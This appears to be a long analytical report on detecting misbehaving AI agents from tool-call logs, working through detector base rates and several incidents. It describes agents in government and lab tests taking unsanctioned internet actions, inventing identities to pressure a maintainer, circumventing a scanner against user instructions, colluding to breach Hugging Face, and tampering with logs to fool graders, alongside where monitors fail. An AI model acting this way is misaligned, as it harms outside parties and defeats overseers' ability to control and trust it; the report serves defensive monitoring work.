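Tool calls contain customers' names, addresses, messages and account numbers. An operator who stores them for security creates a second copy of the company's most sensitive data, which someone can steal or misuse. Zavrak accepts that metadata may be the only option where privacy rules forbid inspecting content. Detection from metadata alone had an AUROC of 0.64.

The right choice depends on the agent. If it follows a strict procedure with narrow tools, an operator can check the tool names and their order without storing any text, and the refund before the look-up would still stand out. Not storing text loses more for an agent that can write to anyone or choose any account, because a harmful call can differ from a normal one in a single argument.

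An operator can store the arguments of tool calls and drop the results, which are often much longer and may contain whole customer records. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that asks a language model to judge whether each call serves the user's request. The prompt includes the request, the tool names and the arguments, but no results. On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck had an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, without any training on that benchmark. Meta, which published the prompt, had evaluated it on AgentDojo, so these scores may be somewhat inflated.

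With Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck flagged 88% of successful attacks and 4% of harmless sessions on AgentDojo. On AgentDrift, which includes harmless sessions written to look suspicious, it flagged 87% of successful attacks and 31% of harmless sessions. Before using it, an operator would have to test it on their own sessions and be willing to show the tool-call arguments to another model, possibly one run by an outside company.

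Embeddings stored in place of text still need protection. They are useful because, unlike hashes, they preserve what the text is about, so they can reveal, for example, that a message concerns a cancer appointment.

An operator could also score each session when it ends and delete the text of those that look harmless. With XGBoost's false-positive rate in Zavrak's test, an operator with 5,000 harmless sessions a day would keep the text of about 355. But the operator would also delete the text of the attacks that the detector missed, about 7% of them in that test. If a company learns weeks later that one of its tools was malicious, as the users of postmark-mcp did, it will want to read those sessions. Keeping all the text for a short fixed period, with access only for investigators, protects privacy less but leaves time for such discoveries.

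Storing an agent's transcript doesn't help detect some attacks, however long it is kept. In the silent thefts that King and colleagues recorded, the transcript showed neither the reading of the password nor its copying. Operating-system records of the files a tool opens and the connections it makes raised the average AUROC for those attacks from 0.586 to 0.976.

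## Rare actions outside the task in UK government tests

Resource amplification and data theft start with someone who wants to misuse an agent, but an agent can also go beyond its task when nobody is attacking it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities, found this in its tests in July 2026.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In each run, an agent had to break into a "cyber range", a simulated company network, and find a hidden piece of data. AISI left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure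 the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a restricted environment to get online. It is also unclear how far they believed the outside world was part of the exercise. This makes the case a fairly pure example of excess, because the agents were trying to do the job AISI had set but used means that nobody had approved.

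### What the 19 actions count

Agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8% of the runs, with an average of 1.9 actions in each affected run. Both figures look quite different when the runs are divided by model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
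| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

AISI says both of Sol's actions came from one run, which leaves nine of the ten runs for Mythos 5. AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained line of activity, though no single run can account for more than nine actions if each of the ten runs had at least one.

Finding no cases among the other five models is weak evidence that they are safer. If their true rate were 5%, 44 runs would still contain no cases about one time in ten. The 21% rate for Mythos 5 is uncertain because the runs influenced each other. Some agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

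An "action" in this list is also much larger than a tool call. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company's commentary on AISI's longer technical report, describes one run that created 145 code repositories, 33 software releases, four GitHub organisations and four public snippets. Those are 186 objects, while AISI's whole catalogue has 19 actions. The run may have taken more or fewer than 186 tool calls, since an agent can create many objects with one script.

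The 8% figure probably doesn't apply to other tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber-evaluation runs and found six in which a model had compromised a real organisation's systems, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). That is about one run in 23,500. However, Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts.

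### Why the total number of calls would not help

AISI's incident report doesn't give the number of tool calls per run. The closest figure is the number of messages AISI reviewed afterwards, which Chaos Labs puts at 212,840, or about 1,745 per run. If each call produced two messages, the agent's request and the tool's result, the average run had a little under 900 calls. This is a rough guess, because one message can contain several calls or none.

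Twenty calls to outside services would add only about 2% to a run of that length, and they might not raise the total at all. According to *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026), each agent worked until it solved the challenge or ran out of budget. An agent that gives up on the range and spends the rest of its budget on a stranger's project may therefore make about as many calls as one that keeps trying the range and fails. A high count would mostly indicate that the agent hadn't solved the challenge.

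By contrast, an alert threshold based on earlier tests would probably have flagged many of the 122 July runs, most of which had nothing wrong with them. Pignati reports that after the incident, AISI searched about 40,000 older runs containing roughly four million messages. Those runs averaged about 100 messages each, and the July runs were about 17 times as long.

AISI also has a reason not to set the limit low. In its research on test budgets, raising the cap on an agent's computation changed how capable the agent appeared. The worst run lasted 34.5 hours, according to the timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces from the technical report. A shorter time limit would have ended that run sooner, but it would also have ended any legitimate run that needed as long.

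### An alert at the first call

AISI's security team found the unsanctioned activity on 28 July, when its general network monitoring flagged a single unusual connection sending data from a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents while they worked.

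Tool names would have helped little in detecting these actions, because the agents worked on a Linux machine set up for security testing and their assigned job was to attack computers. Pignati reports AISI's view that live monitoring is hard in such tests because intended and unsanctioned behaviour both look like hacking. One difference between the two is the destination of the tool calls.

An operator could therefore keep a separate count for each category of action. These rules are invented, but they would suit a test like AISI's:

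| What the call does | Part of the task? | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks an address inside the range | Yes | None |
| Downloads a tool from a public site | Yes | Only at an unusual number |
| Uses an anonymity network | No | First call |
| Opens an account or posts on an outside service | No | First call |
| Sends a message to someone outside the test | No | First call |

Like a limit of zero on tools that a job doesn't need, the last three rules work at any length of run.

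The categories need both a destination and a type of action. Agents have good reasons to download tools from GitHub, but they also posted malicious code there. A list of approved sites that included GitHub would have allowed both. A network log may not distinguish the downloads from the posts, since most web traffic is encrypted and the log then contains only the site's name and the amount of data. To tell them apart, the operator would need the arguments of the call or a record from GitHub.

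Searching for outside addresses without a list of expected ones produces many irrelevant matches. Anthropic scanned its stored transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the matches. The first scan flagged 9.2 million of roughly 481 million transcripts, a total given in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An agent may not have contacted every address that appears in its transcript, so a record of actual connections would give far fewer matches.

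An alert triggered by the first call still comes after that call has run, which matters if the call can't be undone. AISI is now building finer network controls into its ranges and monitoring that can block actions as well as flag them. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recommends that testers also keep network records and transcripts good enough to identify a violation promptly. Testers would need both to work out what an agent did before the block.

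### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that went beyond its instructions during ordinary internal work. OpenAI had given some staff access to the model, which was trained to work alone for very long periods. One task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. Under the contest's own instructions, entrants submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour getting past restrictions meant to prevent this, then submitted its results there. Earlier models had given up when they met the restrictions.

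A single submission made the results public. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

The hour before the submission might have offered a better chance to intervene. If the software refused many calls in that hour, an alert on refusals could have fired before anything left the company. OpenAI doesn't say how many calls failed. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) finds the same gap across the incident reports it reviews, which don't give the number of blocked attempts or the number of attempts before one succeeded. Without those figures, nobody can estimate how much warning a count of refusals would give.

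In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, and the model kept trying through a series of steps that could each look acceptable. It told the user that it was avoiding the scanner. A reviewer could have learned this from the text of the session, but probably not from tool names and times.

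OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, as it grows, for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. This response falls between a hard stop and an alert alone, since a false alarm delays the job rather than ending it.

OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI gives no recall or false-positive rate, and the model didn't necessarily repeat the same behaviour in each replay. OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention, though it was still adjusting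 the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

The "low severity" is partly due to luck. In one missed case, the model ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. A tool-call counter would have recorded this as one ordinary command-line call.

### The log beside the instructions

The GitHub submission would have been correct if OpenAI had asked the model to enter the contest. Suppose two agents finish the same experiment and submit the result to the contest's public page. The first agent's user wrote "enter this in the contest", and the second's wrote "post this to Slack only". Only the second agent's call is excessive, but the two calls can match in tool, destination, arguments and time of day, so a detector that sees only the calls cannot tell them apart.

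The second agent's session resembles a prompt injection, but the contest's organisers were addressing entrants in general and weren't attacking anyone. A reviewer who searched the text for malicious instructions would find none. To spot the problem, the reviewer would have to know that the user's instruction took priority.

An action can be unwanted even when the model has technical permission to take it. In another case that OpenAI's safeguards missed, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began connecting to other machines. It got into several of its own user's machines and tried but failed to get into some belonging to other employees. An access log would list the first group as permitted and the second as refused, but OpenAI counts both as unwanted because the model had no good reason to look at either.

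A reviewer needs the task's original instructions, any later changes and approvals, and the permissions in force at the time, stored with the log. The agent's own version of the instructions is less reliable in a long session. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as runs grew longer. Pignati reports that in AISI's runs, the summaries that replaced older text could turn a suspicion that someone was real into a false certainty that they were part of the test.

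AISI's prompt identified which networks the agents could attack, but it didn't say what they could do on the public internet or rule out deceiving people. AISI says such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models with safety training. Few people would take the omission as permission to send malicious files to strangers, but a program that checks calls only against a list of prohibitions would have found no violation. A list of permitted actions handles this better because it excludes by default anything its writers didn't foresee.

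The instructions can also be wrong. In several of AISI's runs, a configuration error caused the intended way into the range to be listed as out of scope in the prompt, so an agent could not finish properly without breaking its written instructions. A program comparing those logs with the prompt would have flagged the intended solution.

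## Activity spread over many sessions: two attacks on outside systems

AISI's testers could in principle have caught each unsanctioned action in the run where it happened. Catching such actions is harder when the work is split across many sessions, because a reviewer may find nothing wrong with any one session. Two real attacks were split up this way. In 2025, human attackers had Claude carry out an espionage campaign in small pieces. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to attack another company, although nobody had asked them to.

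### An espionage campaign in ordinary-looking pieces

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

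The attackers ran Claude Code inside their own software, which split each break-in into small technical jobs, such as checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate subagents. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software tracked the whole attack and combined the results of many sessions, while Anthropic had to piece the attack together from individual requests.

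Anthropic supplied the model, but the attackers ran the tools. The company could see what Claude asked for and what the attackers' software sent back, and it describes four signs:

- Volume and rate: at its peak, the activity included thousands of requests, at several operations per second.
- Targets: Claude worked against several of the roughly 30 organisations at the same time.
- Duration: the work carried on across sessions over several days.
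- Balance of text: Claude took in far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic reads as a sign that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person.

These are all metadata except the targets. Anthropic estimated, partly from the pace and volume of requests, that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

Anthropic says only that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". It doesn't say which measure crossed which threshold, or how long the attackers had been active by then. The company spent another ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them. It has since begun prototyping early detection systems for autonomous attacks, which suggests that its existing systems reacted later than it wanted.

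Anthropic's report contains no log extracts and no technical indicators, such as network addresses that other companies could look for in their own records. So outsiders can't check the request rates, the 80% to 90% estimate or the attribution to China.

### What a high request rate shows

A high request rate shows that software is sending the requests rather than a person typing them, but most automation is harmless. Anthropic calls the request rates "physically impossible", and no person could type several requests per second. People who use coding agents don't type each request either, and a company whose software starts 20 subagents to check 20 files may well reach the same rate.

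The result also depends on the period over which an operator measures the rate. At two operations per second, 3,000 requests take 25 minutes. Averaged over a day, they come to one every 29 seconds, which would not stand out among heavy users. Anthropic doesn't say how long the peak lasted.

The number of targets is probably more informative, because few customers other than security firms have a reason to probe 30 unrelated organisations. However, the attackers posed as security firms. An alert on the number of targets would flag both real firms and attackers, so a reviewer would have to ask for proof that the organisations had agreed to the tests.

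### About 58 messages per agent

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied private data and code. OpenAI had given the agents a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to exploit a particular software flaw. It had launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel and intended each to work alone.

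OpenAI later gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many of the agents had impossible tasks. These agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave notes for one another in a shared service that supplied software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the service to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

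The 70,000 messages and files average about 58 for each of the 1,200 agents. For an agent that ran for all five days, that is about one every two hours. This rate looks normal for a program that works around the clock, but the total is notable because OpenAI had not meant the agents to communicate at all.

The average per agent depends heavily on whether one counts entries or files, because the agents cut their files into pieces and each piece became a separate entry on the board. The categories that Wijk and colleagues list for 7 to 13 July add up to about 1.12 million entries, or roughly 930 per agent. About 973,000 of those entries are pieces of just 5,161 files.

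The figures 58 and 930 are not counts of tool calls. Many agents sent their files with scripts, so one call could post hundreds of entries. Neither the investigators nor OpenAI published the total number of tool calls, but the investigators say that one agent's transcript often ran to many millions of tokens. As a rough guess, if each call took 1,000 tokens, including its result and the agent's reasoning, a transcript of three million tokens would contain 3,000 calls. Sending 58 messages with one call each would then make up only about 2% of the agent's calls.

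Long runs were still a risk factor. OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026) finds that agents with more room to reason were more likely to end up on the board. According to the report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A long run on one of these tasks might therefore have been a good reason to look at the log, though many of the agents flagged this way would only have been stuck.

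### The total at the shared service

A counter on the package service could have picked up the unusual volume without tracking which agent did what. On 20 July, when OpenAI copied the storage area that held the board, the area contained about 20 million entries. Only about 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. From a first inspection, Wijk and colleagues estimate that under 5% of the rest came from legitimate use of the service. If so, legitimate use accounted for fewer than a million entries, less than a twentieth of the total.

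An alert on the total would very likely have fired if OpenAI knew the normal level. It might have fired early, because 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, about 22 each, within three hours of the first message on the main board.

The volume of traffic had already caused an alert. Agents had used an earlier board on the same service, and on 4 July their heavy activity made the service unavailable. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day. In effect, the threshold was the amount of traffic the service could take before it failed.

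### Alerts before and after the attack

OpenAI's report makes it possible to separate what its systems recorded from what people noticed:

| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders of incident response still didn't know how significant the board was |
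| 27 June | An alert reported scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package service | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control, and rebuilt the service; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
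| 19 July | An alert reported unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service | About five and a half hours later, responders began to stop the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service | The two companies compared findings, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

The alert of 27 June fired two weeks before the attack, and responders traced it to the right test, but the run continued. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice, but ExploitGym agents, like those in the UK institute's test runs, are supposed to attack software, so a scan is easy to dismiss as part of the task.

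By contrast, OpenAI's account mentions no alert from 7 to 18 July. Agents reached the public internet just after midnight on 8 July, more than three days before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's systems recorded enough for the company to date these steps to the minute afterwards, but nobody connected them with the attack until 20 July, nine days after the first extraction. The alert that led to the discovery concerned other agents, which were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

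IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), an outside commentary, stresses the warning signs that OpenAI missed despite having evidence of suspicious behaviour. This criticism fits the alerts of June and early July well, but it fits the attack itself less well because no alert fired for responders to act on.

OpenAI has since expanded a monitor that reads agents' reasoning along with their tool calls, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, the run continued because nobody had decided to stop it. According to OpenAI, the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company reached this conclusion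 in hindsight and gives no false-positive rate.

### Reading the logs afterwards

The three investigators from METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits, starting on 29 July. The 1.2 million board entries and about 1,300 transcripts were far too much for them to read, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The agents made mistakes, and in one case missed a large amount of data for some time. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that the model misled them.

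The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated these and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved the exact times. Without times for individual actions, an investigator can count what each agent did but can't easily tell which agent acted first or which copied another. Some activity was also missing, partly because the agents' software environments reset during the runs. The investigators believe they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

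In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also interfered with the software that ran their tool calls, so the log showed a command or result that did not match what had happened. The tampering was aimed at fooling the test's scorer, and the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. OpenAI says that the tampering attempts it observed did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may be compatible if OpenAI means that no agent altered a stored record, because an unaltered record can still contain a false result, which tamper-evident storage would not reveal.

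### Linking sessions, and the cost of false links

Adding up calls across sessions requires an identifier that the sessions share. Each of the obvious ones has gaps, and each can also connect people who have nothing to do with one another:

| Identifier | What it brings together | Gap in these two cases | Example of a false link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Requests from one customer | GTG-1002 used more than one account | A large company whose departments share an account |
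| Agent | Calls by one agent in several systems | Many OpenAI agents used the same credential for the package service until early July | Two agents that use the same name |
| Target | Sessions aimed at one organisation | Agents often reached Hugging Face through other services | Thousands of ordinary users of a popular site |
| Time | Actions in the same minutes | OpenAI's transcripts lacked times for individual actions | Unrelated customers at a busy hour |

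The agents ran into the identity problem too. They signed their messages with names they had chosen, and on 13 July one of them accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages to prove who wrote them. Wijk and colleagues found at least 19 agents that had set this up, and 429 messages with these signatures. An operator can avoid the problem by giving each agent its own credential, which the agent can't choose or share, and having every service record it.

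Grouping by target could have revealed the attack as it grew. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. They had many different tasks, so hundreds of them had no ordinary reason to turn to the same outside company within hours. But a count of direct network connections to Hugging Face would have missed many of them because they went through other services. OpenAI would have had to search the text of the tool calls for the company's name.

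The identifiers that finally linked the attack to OpenAI were much more specific. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials that OpenAI had found, but Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. A credential is a long random string, so two companies are very unlikely to hold the same one by chance. Each company had part of the evidence, so OpenAI had to contact Hugging Face to confirm the match.

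Looser links quickly produce false alarms, because the number of possible pairs grows with roughly the square of the number of sessions. The hypothetical support agent handles 5,000 sessions a day, which makes about 12.5 million pairs. A rule that wrongly links one pair in 100,000 would create 125 false links a day. False links can also join sessions into larger groups. If one session shares an internet address with a second, and the second shares a delivery address with a third, the software may treat all three as one customer.

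The totals for such groups are hard to interpret. Suppose forty employees of a wholesale customer each ask the support agent one question from the same office. At three calls per session, the agent makes 120 calls. It also makes 120 calls for forty fake accounts that each look up one stranger's order, and those accounts may share an internet address too. To tell the groups apart, a reviewer has to check whose orders the agent looked up. The operator could link only sessions that share a rare value, such as a payment card number. The office would then no longer cause a false alarm, but forty fake accounts with forty different cards would look like separate customers.

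## Snowflake's review of 610 flagged sessions

When software flags a session, someone has to find out whether the alert is real, and few companies publish the results of that work. Snowflake, which sells a cloud platform for storing and analysing data, did so in October 2026. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Snowflake describes running a detector on its own staff's agent sessions and reviewing 610 that the detector flagged:

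| Outcome of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Snowflake plans to include the detector in a product that SiliconANGLE's *Snowflake debuts Cortex AI Gateway to govern and monitor enterprise AI agents* (2026) describes as a central layer through which companies connect and monitor their agents. The figures therefore come from the product's seller, which doesn't publish the sessions behind them. Still, a company trying to flatter its product would be unlikely to report that 92% of the flagged sessions were legitimate.

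### Triage, then adjudication

The detector analyzes each session's log, including messages, tool calls, results and times. Software first replaces identities with aliases and removes sensitive data. If a final scan still finds sensitive data, the software marks the session as failed and sends none of the session to a model. The software splits long sessions into overlapping pieces and combines the findings into one result per session.

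In a second post, Snowflake describes what appears to be the same detector with a wider scope. A lightweight model screens everything and picks out what looks dangerous. A stronger model then judges those cases using extra context, such as the user's role and what the user had permission to test.

This saves money because the expensive model reads only a small part of the traffic, and it can remove most false alarms. Anthropic uses two stages in a classifier that decides whether Claude Code may act without asking. On 10,000 real tool calls, its false-positive rate was 8.5% after the first stage and 0.4% after the full process, according to a summary by gu-log (2026). The later checks therefore cleared about 95% of the false flags. But they can't catch an attack that the first stage missed, and they may clear a real one by mistake.

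### Why security work looks like an attack

Most of the 561 authorised sessions involved security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks, analysis of monitoring data or code optimisation. Attackers do much of the same work. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out whether former employees' accounts can still open the payroll database. The agent tries each account and records which ones work. Someone who had stolen those accounts would do the same, so the two logs could contain identical tool calls.

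Snowflake found that neither the mechanics of an action nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context. Its reviewers looked at the original request, the agent's actions, evidence of authorisation, and the outcome. In the payroll example, they would need to know who owned the database and whether the owner had approved the check.

The 21 confirmed cases included agents that exceeded their task and misuse by users. Some were attempts that other controls blocked. Snowflake designed this version mainly to find cybersecurity misuse by users, so it may well have missed agents that exceeded their task in other ways.

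Snowflake doesn't report how many tool calls the sessions contained, so readers can't calculate how many of them a call-count alert would have flagged. Troubleshooting often takes many calls, which suggests that such an alert would have flagged some of the same legitimate work.

### Precision and a missing number

Precision, the share of flagged sessions that are truly bad, is 21 ÷ 610, or 3.4%, so reviewers read about 28 other sessions for each confirmed case. If both candidates and all 26 unresolved sessions were bad, precision would be 8.0%.

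The false-positive rate is a different figure, the share of harmless sessions that the detector flagged. *Beyond the Prompt* doesn't give the number of harmless sessions screened, so the rate can't be calculated. The 561 false alarms would be a rate of 5.6% if the detector screened 10,000 harmless sessions, but 0.06% if it screened a million.

The review's false-positive rate is unknown. The nearest figure is in Snowflake's second post, where the company reports that it now processes about 18,000 internal trajectories (sequences of an agent's objectives, decisions and actions) a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. At that rate, 610 flags would require at least 305,000 trajectories, and 561 false alarms would be at most about 0.18% of them. But Snowflake doesn't connect the daily figures to the 610 sessions, which came from a fixed snapshot of older data, and one trajectory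 may not equal one session.

Recall is unknown too, because Snowflake reports only on flagged sessions. It cautions that the results don't measure accuracy in production, since the detector chose the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard.

### Two trials with context

In one of two other tests in the second post, a three-week trial, Snowflake ran the detector on about 6,000 sessions from staff whose job was to test the company's systems by attacking them. The detector initially found risky activity by every participant, but it issued no alerts once it took into account what they had permission to do.

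This is good evidence that information about authorisation can remove false alarms. It doesn't show that the detector would still catch misuse, because Snowflake mentions no real misuse in that group. Authorised work would be much harder to distinguish from the work of a tester who went slightly beyond an approved test, or of an outsider who took over a tester's account.

The control group consisted of engineers, with about 12,000 trajectories. The detector flagged three people. Snowflake confirmed one detection, in which an agent had stopped a process for all users of a shared cloud workspace. This may have taken a single command. The other two people were doing software development that resembled mapping a network. The resulting precision of 33% isn't comparable with the 3.4%, because it counts people and covers only three cases.

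As an extra check, three models reviewed every trajectory, including those the detector had classified as harmless, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. This can reveal attacks the detector missed, although Snowflake doesn't say whether it did. If all three models made the same mistake, no person would review the case.

### When attacks are rare

Even a good detector has low precision if almost no sessions contain an attack. The best detector in Zavrak's tests of tool-call logs had a recall of 0.927 and a false-positive rate of 0.071. Suppose it screens 100,000 sessions, of which 10 contain an attack:

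- Attacks flagged: 10 × 0.927 ≈ 9
- Harmless sessions flagged: 99,990 × 0.071 ≈ 7,099
- Precision: 9.27 ÷ (9.27 + 7,099) ≈ 0.13%

About one alert in 770 is real. For any share of attacked sessions p, recall R and false-positive rate F, the formula is:

precision = p × R ÷ (p × R + (1 − p) × F)

The same detector gives very different results as p changes:

| Share of sessions with an attack | Attacks flagged per 100,000 sessions | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
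|---|---|---|---|
| 86%, as in Zavrak's data | 79,960 | 976 | 98.8% |
| 8% | 7,416 | 6,532 | 53% |
| 1% | 927 | 7,029 | 12% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 7,099 | 0.13% |

The high share of attacks in Zavrak's data is reasonable for comparing detectors, but a reader who looked only at precision would expect nearly every alert to be real. Abbasi and colleagues checked eleven evaluations of detectors for agents and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share.

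Some researchers adjust for this, but their results depend on the rate they choose. *StepShield* (2026) calculates precision for a test in which 8.1% of the sessions contain rogue behaviour, a base rate it calls realistic. A language model acting as judge, with a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%, reaches a precision of about 60%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses a similar rate of 8%, based on the share of requests to language models that are malicious, and acknowledges that agents may misbehave at a different rate. If only 10 sessions in 100,000 were bad, the *StepShield* judge's precision would fall from about 60% to 0.17%.

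The problem long predates language-model agents. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems. In the example with 10 attacks, the detector could flag only about nine of the 99,990 harmless sessions if half its alerts were to be real. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, more than 700 times lower than the one Zavrak measured.

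Accuracy, the share of all sessions classified correctly, makes the problem even harder to see. Software that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on those 100,000 sessions. Snowflake mentions 98.2% accuracy with fast models but doesn't describe the test data.

Precision also depends on what the harmless sessions look like. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that, with attacks in 2% of sessions, one detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were written to look suspicious. Snowflake's security staff produce many harmless sessions that look suspicious, so a detector tested mainly on ordinary office tasks would probably be less precise at Snowflake than in its tests.

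### A hundred alerts a day without an attack

A call-count threshold set at a percentile is also a problem when attacks are rare. If an agent handles 10,000 sessions a day and the alert fires above the 99th percentile, the operator can expect about 100 alerts a day, whether or not anyone attacks.

One attack that makes hundreds of calls would raise the total to 101, with a precision of 1%.

The daily total can still be useful. If sessions are independent, it will usually fall between 80 and 120. A malicious tool server that prolonged 500 sessions would raise it to about 600, an obvious increase, but an attack on five sessions would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. The total is useful only if software doesn't recalculate the threshold from that day's sessions, because that would bring the total back to about 100.

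Detectors that judge each call separately are also more likely to raise a false alarm in longer sessions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that one detector, Wolf Defender, wrongly flagged 0.9% of harmless tool outputs, enough to stop 3.1% of tasks. Another, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% and would have stopped 69.1% of tasks. At Wolf Defender's rate, a session with 50 harmless tool outputs would have a 36% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent.

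### Requiring two signals

One remedy is to alert only when two signals both fire. Suppose each signal has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If they are independent, both fire in 64% of attacks and 0.01% of harmless sessions. Among the 100,000 sessions, requiring both would catch about six of the 10 attacks and raise about 10 false alarms, a precision of 39%. One signal alone would catch eight and raise about 1,000 false alarms, a precision of 0.8%.

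Requiring more than one signal would miss the two attacks that only one signal would have caught. An operator can instead alert when any signal fires. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a model looked for prompt injections in several versions of the same web page, and counting a detection in any version raised its recall from 73.7% to 87.7%. That rule can't lower the number of false alarms, so it suits initial screening better than alerts that wake someone at night.

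The 39% figure depends on the signals being independent, which they often aren't. For example, an agent might spend an afternoon debugging a program that won't start. It makes 150 calls, several of them refused because it lacks permission. It reads configuration files in places it rarely visits and tries to connect to several machines to see which one responds. Alerts for call count, refusals, unusual order and new destinations could all fire from this one harmless cause, so they shouldn't be counted as four separate pieces of evidence.

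To see how much this matters, suppose that 2% of harmless sessions are debugging sessions like this one. Each signal fires in 40% of those and in 0.2% of all other harmless sessions, so its overall false-positive rate is still about 1%. Even if the signals are independent within each group, they now fire together in about 0.32% of harmless sessions:

| Rule | Attacks flagged, out of 10 | False alarms | Precision |
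|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Two signals, fully independent | 6.4 | 10 | 39% |
| Two signals, both common in debugging | 6.4 | 320 | 2% |
| Three signals, all common in debugging | 5.1 | 128 | 4% |

An operator can test whether two signals are independent by using past sessions that reviewers found harmless. Two independent signals that each fire in 1% of 10,000 such sessions would fire together in about one of them. The signals in this example would fire together in 32, so they are not independent.

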